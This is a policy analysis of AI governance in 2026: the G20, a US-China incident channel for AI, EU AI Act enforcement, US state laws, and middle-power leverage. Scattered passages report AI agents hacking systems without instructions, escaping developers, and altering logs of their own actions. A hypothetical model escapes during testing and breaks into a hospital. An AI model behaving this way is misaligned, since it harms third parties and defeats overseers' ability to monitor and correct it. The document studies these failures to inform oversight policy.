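Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 from the United States in 2027. According to Libnanews, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Paris meeting that he wanted the group to prioritize AI and offered the expertise of the British testing institute. He also talked about AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia, which may make governments that are tired of warnings more willing to discuss the subject.

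The G20 would bring back the problem that the Paris Call avoided, because its members include the United States and China and normally agree on texts by consensus. A British draft that named loss of control might therefore end up resembling the New Delhi text. Burnham could instead seek something narrow, such as common definitions of a serious incident, which Washington could accept without conceding anything about catastrophic risk. Finance ministers do much of the G20's work, and the American one has already attended a meeting on the subject.

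Joint declarations also depend less on consensus than they used to. When the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and objected to a joint declaration, South Africa and most of the other members adopted one anyway. Britain would be reluctant to treat its closest ally that way, but other governments now have a precedent for publishing without the United States if it blocks every joint declaration on AI.

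## The incident channel between the United States and China

Six days after Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. By 25 September 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up an incident channel. This is the only AI agreement from that autumn that includes both leading AI powers, and no other country is part of it.

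### How the deal came about

The idea predated the hoax posts. Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said there that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that they could hold such talks because the United States was "in the lead". China confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

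Bessent made the alert proposal in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on exports of advanced chips. The two countries' most bitter dispute about AI is over those controls, so excluding them made an agreement much easier to reach.

Trump could accept the channel without changing his mind about catastrophic risk because it had few drawbacks and some useful side benefits. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. An official only has to believe that AI agents sometimes hack things without instructions, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer, to see the value of a quick explanation. The channel also gave the two presidents something to announce after a summit with no major breakthroughs.

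CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up". He thought America led by at least a year, perhaps two. He treated that lead as a reason not to share, which is compatible with Bessent's view that it is a reason to talk, as long as the talks require very little sharing.

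### Two texts and two names

The White House published its account of the deal's terms in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

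| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI", with no mention of a new name |
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
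| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The texts otherwise match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording. But Chinese officials do not seem to have adopted Trump's name for the technology. Official accounts of remarks that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, made in October and November still use the term "artificial intelligence."

The different names probably do no harm for now, but they could matter later. If the planned federal definition of "super intelligence" covered only systems far more capable than people, an American official could argue that a hacking agent like today's had not caused an "SI incident", even though the Chinese text would still cover it.

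Neither government said what would count as an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the original American proposal was about AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

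### What Bessent offered in November

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech prepared for a New York dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

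He also narrowed the channel's purpose. According to Newsroom America's summary of the speech, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models. This most naturally means that each government would report on models from its own country. That is a more demanding promise than sharing news of threats in general, because a government would have to volunteer embarrassing information about its own companies.

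The exchange on testing could be more useful than the alerts. China is outside the network of AI testing institutes, so Chinese and American testers have no regular way to compare methods. The two governments could compare instructions and scoring rules without giving each other access to any model. They would have to be more careful with tests for weapons knowledge, because the questions can be sensitive, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model may help a rival as well as a tester.

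ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, but he said that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced. This is very different from calling the danger a hoax, though he may have been thinking more of hacking and military accidents than of a loss of human control.

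### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit where Trump spoke against globalist regulation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Chinese account did not mention the incident channel.

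The meeting seems to have added only an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so the evidence is the word of one American participant.

Xi and Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers military operations generally, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of what would count as human involvement. A commander might approve a whole operation and let software choose the targets, or might have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge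 of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

At the time of the Shenzhen summit, the United States and China had agreed to build an incident channel but had not shown that one existed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. That wording is weaker than that of the September texts, which described an agreement to establish one. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

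Officials were due to work on the details at the November round of the dialogue. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the date as 27 November and says that teams from both countries had been settling the agenda and the participants. It is unclear whether the round took place. Even if it did, settling an agenda and a list of participants does little to prepare either country to receive an urgent call at any hour.

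### What China wants

China's public position is closer to the coalition's than to Trump's. Xi said at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, and voted for the UN's scientific panel, which the United States voted against.

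China also wants global institutions. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions at the UN on creating an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Hosting the organization would give Beijing prestige and some influence over the agenda, and many developing countries would welcome the organization's emphasis on access to AI.

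The two governments therefore want different things from their dialogue. In October Wang Yi said they should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. That is roughly what Kratsios had wanted to prevent when he responded to the September deal by repeating that dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

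However, like the United States, China does not want to slow AI development. It rejects calls to do so and objects to what it regards as fearmongering. Beijing has an interest in opposing a pause, since one agreed now could leave its companies permanently behind. Wang said that countries should guard against risks and also cooperate so that AI serves common prosperity. China also stayed out of both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, which asked for outside evaluation of frontier models.

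Almost any government could endorse human control of AI in general, so China's statements supporting it are weak evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. A more informative test would be whether China agreed to tell a rival if a Chinese model escaped human control.

### How a warning would travel

For an incident channel to work, a developer must notice that something has gone wrong and tell its government, officials must then decide that the event is serious enough to report, and someone with authority must contact a counterpart who can act on the message. If any step fails, no useful warning arrives.

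A hotline between governments cannot make a company report an incident to its own government sooner, and the summer's incidents show how slow that step can be. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI took even longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

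Beijing may have an advantage in learning about AI failures. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have given operators of critical infrastructure as little as an hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The rules create a reporting routine, though they were not written for runaway AI agents and a frightened company can still hide a failure. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is still reviewing how American agencies learn about AI failures.

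The July attack also suggests that the victim's government should be able to start the conversation. If the channel had been only for admitting responsibility, it would have gone unused for those four days, when the victim's government could otherwise have asked whether the agents were American.

The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to choose. If officials report only deaths or damage to essential services, they will leave out near misses that both countries could learn from, but if they report every agent that ignores an instruction, an important message could get lost among hundreds of others. The right threshold also depends on the channel's purpose. To prevent a war, the two governments need to explain events that look like attacks. To prevent a loss of control, they would also need to share incidents that nobody abroad noticed, such as a model copying itself inside its developer's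 own servers.

Neither government has much reason to report such a case, because a report would reveal how capable the country's best unreleased models are and how poorly the developer controls them. The channel is therefore more likely to carry warnings about visible damage across borders than early signs of the catastrophe that people worry about most.

A further problem is that anyone can download some of the best Chinese models. A criminal in a third country could use one to attack an American hospital, and Beijing would have no way of knowing about the incident before Washington did.

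### Would the other side believe it?

Even if the warning arrives in time, the government that receives it has to decide whether it is true, because a state caught hacking its rival would also have a reason to blame a runaway AI agent.

As an illustration, suppose that Beijing traces 100 intrusions to American computers and that 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. Washington calls after every accident. If it also makes a false call after 5 per cent of the deliberate operations, Beijing receives 24 calls, of which 20 are honest, so a call is true 83 per cent of the time. If Washington lies after half of the deliberate operations, Beijing receives 60 calls and only a third of them are true. In general, with *a* as the share of intrusions that are accidents and *f* as the share of deliberate ones followed by a false call, the chance that a call is honest is

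*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) · *f*).

The channel therefore loses most of its value if either side habitually uses it to excuse its own actions. The two sides already distrust each other. According to TechRadar, American officials have cited reports that hackers used Chinese AI tools in cyberattacks, and China regularly accuses the United States of hacking.

A caller could support its account with evidence, such as logs of what the agent did and the instructions it had received. But a rival could learn from detailed logs how the model works and what its developer monitors, and Trump ruled out that kind of openness in September. The two sides could agree in advance to share a small set of information, such as the addresses of the computers involved and a way to block the agent. The victim could then use it to limit the damage even if it doubted the caller's explanation.

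Governments can also say nothing and hope that nobody finds out. After the Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months later. The fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident, but an AI agent may leave few traces, and OpenAI's agents altered logs of their own actions.

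### Older hotlines

Many people compare the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up the link the following June, and they chose a teleprinter because written messages gave leaders time to translate and think.

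During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet navy might have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American attack. A message saying that a hacking agent was not acting for the US government would have a similar purpose.

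The nuclear hotline had advantages that the AI channel lacks. Operators staffed it at all hours and tested it every hour, both governments fully believed in the danger, and the president did not have to rely on a private company for the facts. In 1971 Washington and Moscow supplemented the hotline with an agreement to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The agreement specified what kind of event obliges a government to call, which the September texts do not.

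The record of the US-China military line is more discouraging, because China cut off communication when the risk of a misunderstanding was highest. Beijing suspended the line in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries agreed to restore the line in November 2023 but rarely used it.

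There are signs of improvement. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on the subject as soon as possible. But the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements.

Beijing may be more willing to keep an AI line open than a military one. Chinese strategists have long suspected that better crisis communication makes it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China's coast, which China wants them to stop doing. A warning about a runaway AI agent has no such drawback, and either country could need to explain itself. But suspending a line is an easy way to show anger, and the 2022 case suggests that China will do it over an unrelated dispute.

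Both comparisons also show the value of practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Officials from both countries could work through some scenarios together, starting with one about a fictional AI agent in a hospital network, and test whether their colleagues answer the phone.

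### A narrow deal

The channel is good evidence that governments can cooperate on AI without agreeing about catastrophic risk. It did not require either side to give up models or chips, or to delay development.

That is also why other governments should not expect the deal to lead to restraint. Outside inspections or limits on training would be a heavy burden for both countries. Warnings depend less on verification than limits on AI would, since a true warning is useful even if nobody inspects anything. But without verification, neither side can tell whether the other's silence means that nothing has happened.

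Other countries benefit if the two strongest powers are less likely to misread each other, but they would not receive warnings themselves. Australia would have been no better informed about the Medicare breach if the channel had existed in June. A government in Australia's position could ask Washington for a similar channel and describe it as a measure against hacking, which the administration has already shown it can accept.

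The more immediate weakness is that the channel depends on trade talks and on two men. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. This puts AI on the agenda of officials who meet often and can reach their presidents, but also ties a safety measure to talks about tariffs and chips.

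On 16 November the United States announced new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips through data centres abroad, and the next day China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent's own department helped draft the restrictions. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily stop along with the rest of the talks.

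Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. For the AI channel, that would mean technical staff on duty in both capitals, with standing permission to send a warning even during a quarrel over chips or Taiwan.

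## Rules and market pressure that reach foreign developers

A government that cannot get Washington's agreement can still decide what companies may sell on its territory. The European Union has gone furthest in using this power. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break the rules for such models. Most leading developers are American, and they do not need Washington's permission to comply.

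### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the most advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that their developers must address, including hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. An American company that sells such a model in Europe therefore has a legal duty to assess a danger that the US president has called a hoax.

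The law presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, according to Commission guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduces. A common rule of thumb for a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. A model with 600 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fourteen times the threshold. Compute is a crude measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. Its advantage is that a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

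Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and appoint a representative in Europe if they have no base there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* also requires them to reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

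The EU's code of practice turns these duties into procedures. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that 13 independent experts drew up the code. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to prove in some other way that they obey the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

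Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, which is the part that deals with catastrophic risk, and criticized the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta rejected the whole code as too restrictive, and no Chinese company has signed it. The Act still binds all of these companies if they sell in Europe, unlike the Paris Call, which Google, Meta and xAI could stay out of without consequences.

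### Enforcement since August

The Commission can now demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this access can extend to source code. If a company under scrutiny offers to change its behaviour, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

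Because the limit on fines depends on worldwide sales, a company cannot lower it much by selling less in Europe. The largest fine equals 15 per cent of a year's European sales if Europe provides a fifth of the company's total (0.03 ÷ 0.2), but 60 per cent if Europe provides a twentieth, in which case the company might prefer to leave. The threat of a fine therefore works best on companies that already make a large share of their sales there.

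The EU softened the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score applicants for credit, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements are unchanged. The Omnibus kept the rules for frontier models and their enforcement date, although its delays gave industry much of what it wanted on other rules.

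Staffing is a more serious weakness. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. It can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure test environments so it does not have to rely on what companies tell it.

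The office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which seems to be when the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed them. Some of the most advanced developers had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. A second set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data. The companies had to supply those summaries and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules.

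On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about escaped agents, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report is of little use in those cases, though it gives companies a reason to find out.

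### One American model on its way to Europe

Suppose a Californian company that has signed the code plans to train the model in the earlier calculation, here called Heron. The company intends to sell Heron in Europe, so it notifies the Commission before training. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, so the company has to consider systemic risks from then on. Under the code, it should continue development only if it judges those risks acceptable. But the company also defines what counts as acceptable, within limits that the Commission can challenge.

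For the next four months, only the company's staff use Heron, which writes code and runs experiments for its successor. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why this period can be riskier than a public release. Companies often use versions without the usual refusals, and may let them change internal software or start training runs. Customers and outside researchers cannot notice when something goes wrong.

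Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at this stage. It covers companies that place models on the market and companies that put AI systems (models together with the software and tools around them) "into service", which includes supplying them "for own use in the Union". According to the Act's preamble, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, concludes from these passages that the Act plausibly covers Heron as soon as staff start using it for real work, though he calls the question open.

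The Act also has two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo interprets this exemption as ending when internal use begins. The other covers systems that exist solely for scientific research. He doubts that building the next commercial product would qualify.

Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, takes nearly the opposite view. It advises that purely internal models are generally out of scope unless they are essential to providing a product or service, or affect people's rights. Even on that reading, a model that writes most of the code for the company's next product may well be essential to that product, which would bring the model into scope.

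The words "in the Union" matter more for an American developer. The argument that the company is using Heron in the EU is much weaker if only engineers in California use it, and stronger if staff in its Dublin office log in or the company uses Heron's output there. A company could avoid the dispute by keeping its European staff off the model until release.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission would learn fairly little about Heron. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company puts the model on the market. Before then, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The Commission can ask for more, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

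Suppose Heron escapes during a test and breaks into a Belgian hospital's computers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The outlet expects companies to contest this reading. Zhang Ying's legal analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu points to their likely argument, that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. If the official is right, the company would have to explain the break-in to the EU afterward, but would not have had to run a safety test beforehand.

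The rules are clearest if the company sells Heron in Europe. It must then hand over its report, involve outside evaluators and keep watching for incidents. If the Commission found that Heron could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could demand a fix or take Heron off the market. The company could instead release Heron only in America and bar customers by contract from using it in Europe, as Weil suggests for companies that want to avoid the Act. Europeans would then lose the product but could still be harmed by an American who used it to attack them, or by Heron acting on its own.

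Most companies will probably stay in the European market because it is profitable, and the precautions they take for Europe can then protect people elsewhere. Companies don't want to pay for the same enormous training run twice, so tests on Heron's basic abilities, and any fixes made during training, carry over to the version sold in Ohio. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect. It is weaker for precautions that a company can switch on for just one region, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions.

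### State laws inside the United States

Some of the rules that reach furthest into American companies are American. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both deal explicitly with models that a company uses internally. Kwon and Casper compare them with the European rules:

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
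|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Coverage disputed | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| How officials learn who is covered | Companies give notice at the compute threshold | No register | Companies register every two years |
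| Checks on what companies report | Commission can demand access to models | No independent check | No independent check |

The state laws deal with Heron's four months of internal use much more directly than European law does. Distance is not a problem either, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. But a company has to review its risk assessment only before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. Officials see summaries and have to trust the company about the underlying details. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

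US states are still experimenting with AI rules. Zhang describes an Illinois measure that cites both development and release as reasons for regulation, and relies on yearly outside audits to check what companies do between the two. An auditor who could examine the underlying tests would close the largest gap in the California and New York laws.

A December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration aims to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, except those on child safety. It also created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court, for instance by arguing that forcing a company to disclose information violates its freedom of speech. That argument threatens SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements. The German Marshall Fund reports that many legal experts expect challenges to the order itself, because only Congress can override state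 law. Even if the order loses in court, it may discourage other states from legislating.

Congress could do more damage to this source of pressure, or make it unnecessary. Replacing the state laws with a weak federal law would leave foreign governments worse off, while a strong federal law would help them more than anything they could pass themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill, would let federal officials request code, training data and the model itself. However, Kwon and Casper found that its penalties would apply only once a company released a model to outsiders, which is the same gap as in Europe.

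The German Marshall Fund suggests that European officials build links with the California and New York agencies that enforce these laws. This is sensible advice, because state agencies can cooperate with them without sharing the president's view of extinction risk. But SB 53 allows officials to pass companies' reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. Foreign regulators are not on that list, so European officials could learn how California supervises developers without learning what the developers reported.

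### Chips, data centres and public contracts

A few other countries have leverage through the chip supply chain, regardless of the size of their markets. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI processors need. In theory, these countries could refuse to supply any developer that did not accept safety inspections.

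Restricting access to chipmaking technology has worked against China because the United States supported it. Under American pressure, Dutch governments have blocked exports of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019. Restricting American access would be far harder, because ASML's machines contain essential American parts, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection. It would also take effect slowly, since chips already in American data centres would keep working for years.

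Countries that host data centres can attach conditions to planning permission or electricity supply, such as requiring notice of large training runs. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for big sites in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and both countries later signed the Call for Control. A developer that disliked the conditions could build elsewhere, which limits how much any one host can ask for. Norway can probably ask for slightly more than most because its hydropower is cheap.

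Public purchasing is easier to use and gets less attention. A health ministry that buys an AI service can write a contract that requires outside testing and a phone call within a day of any serious incident, with a penalty for breaking these terms. Such terms need no treaty and often no new law. The White House could hardly object in principle, since its own purchasing rules require human oversight and risk management for what it calls high-impact AI. But the contract covers only the product the ministry buys, not a more dangerous model that the company keeps to itself.

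### How Washington can push back

In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". He could act on this threat because American trade law lets the government put tariffs on countries whose rules it considers unfair to American business.

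The United States has more financial leverage than the EU in such a dispute. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra tariff of 2 per cent would come to more than €10 billion a year, which is more than the largest fine that Christoph calculates for Alphabet. American importers and shoppers would pay part of the tariff, so carrying out the threat would also cost the United States money. But the European companies that lost sales would mostly make cars, medicines or machinery, and they would press their governments to drop a case about another company's AI model.

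Tariff threats have worked on a smaller country. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has held firmer. In September 2026, according to etailment, Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. It made this concession even though Trump supported it. An order to withdraw a leading AI model would be a much bigger provocation than a rule about search results, and nobody yet knows whether the Commission would risk it.

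The administration can also pressure the companies. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned American technology firms that weakening Americans' data security to satisfy European or British rules could break American law. Ferguson now helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. He could make a similar argument against letting European officials examine a frontier model's source code, which would leave the company unable to obey both governments.

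The US government's most direct way to counter foreign rules is to cut off access to American models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to some of the company's models, though it later reversed the decision. The order was a warning to the European Commission, whose strongest sanction is to remove a model from the European market. The Commission can threaten that only if European hospitals and companies can manage without the model, and the order showed that the US could withdraw it first.

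Such an order could also hinder safety work, because a rule based on nationality might shut out foreign testers along with foreign customers unless it exempted the testers. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An offer like that depends on the American government allowing it, as well as on the company.

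But cutting off customers costs American companies sales and gives foreigners a reason to look for other suppliers. In December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and concluded that Europe should invest where dependence on others was most dangerous. Each further suspension would strengthen her case and reduce American leverage.

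The United States also offers rewards. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration under Pax Silica, its initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes the aims as protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and strengthening trusted supply chains.

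The partners hope to gain a more secure place in an industry that America leads, but they may lose some of their leverage. Japan and South Korea could hardly threaten to withhold chipmaking materials or memory soon after promising to make supply more dependable. The Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies have the strongest positions, are not among the ten.

Joining Pax Silica has not stopped governments from backing safety measures that Washington avoids. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the Call for Control in September, and Japan and Britain are on the fuller list of governments supporting the Paris Call. Pax Silica might even help them advance such measures. Protecting sensitive technology could easily include protecting frontier models from theft, and a partner that wanted faster warnings about rogue agents could propose them there as an infrastructure security measure.

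### What middle powers could do together

Most of these countermeasures work best against one country at a time, which is the main argument for middle powers to act as a group. Their leaders and advisers have proposed several ways to do this.

At the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, Emmanuel Macron responded to the June suspension by calling on democratic countries to stand together and regulate powerful AI better. He wanted to keep it from authoritarian governments and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. AWP, a Swiss news agency, reported that some democracies planned to start building a cooperation platform within months and to use it to agree on common standards, including for cybersecurity.

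Macron's stated aim was fairly close to American thinking, since both governments want to keep the best models away from hostile states. If the platform's members could show that they guard models well, they would have a good case for an exemption from the next suspension. The Paris Call in November may be an early result, though one of its signatories, Bahrain, is not a democracy. A group of democracies would exclude China, so it could do little about the second-largest source of frontier models.

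In February Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, told an AI safety meeting in New Delhi that middle powers "are not powerless spectators watching from the sidelines" (ANI, 2026). He argued that they make up the largest part of the world economy and that the AI supply chain depends on many countries. He wanted them to agree on shared standards. A developer could leave one small market fairly cheaply, but not a dozen that all made the same demand.

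Christoph suggests that smaller regulators could build on the EU's enforcement without much staff if it produces useful information about models in a form they can use. Chile or New Zealand could then accept a European evaluation as proof of safety. This depends on the EU obtaining something better than paperwork from the companies and being free to share it.

France and the Netherlands want Europe to build more of the technology itself. On 3 December they announced an initiative by eight large European groups, in which Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. Macron said Europe could win the race.

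Critics usually object that middle powers lack the technology to have much influence. Their best models trail the American ones, and they have far less computing power. American technology companies together spend more than €3 billion a week on data centres. If a coalition of middle powers made strict demands, developers could ignore it, and its members would fall further behind.

Macron's answer is to catch up, which is the least convincing reply on safety grounds. Catching up will not happen soon at the current scale of spending, and if it did, one more competitor would have a reason to cut corners. The case for more modest investment is stronger, because a country with some computing power and skilled engineers can test other people's models and keep its hospitals running if the US government cuts off supply.

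Countries can set conditions for buying a product even if they cannot make it. Most countries that regulate aircraft do not build any. AI developers need foreign revenue to pay for their data centres, and they have already accepted the EU's rules on paper. Britain does not have the world's leading developers, but its testing institute has found out things about their models that other governments want to know.

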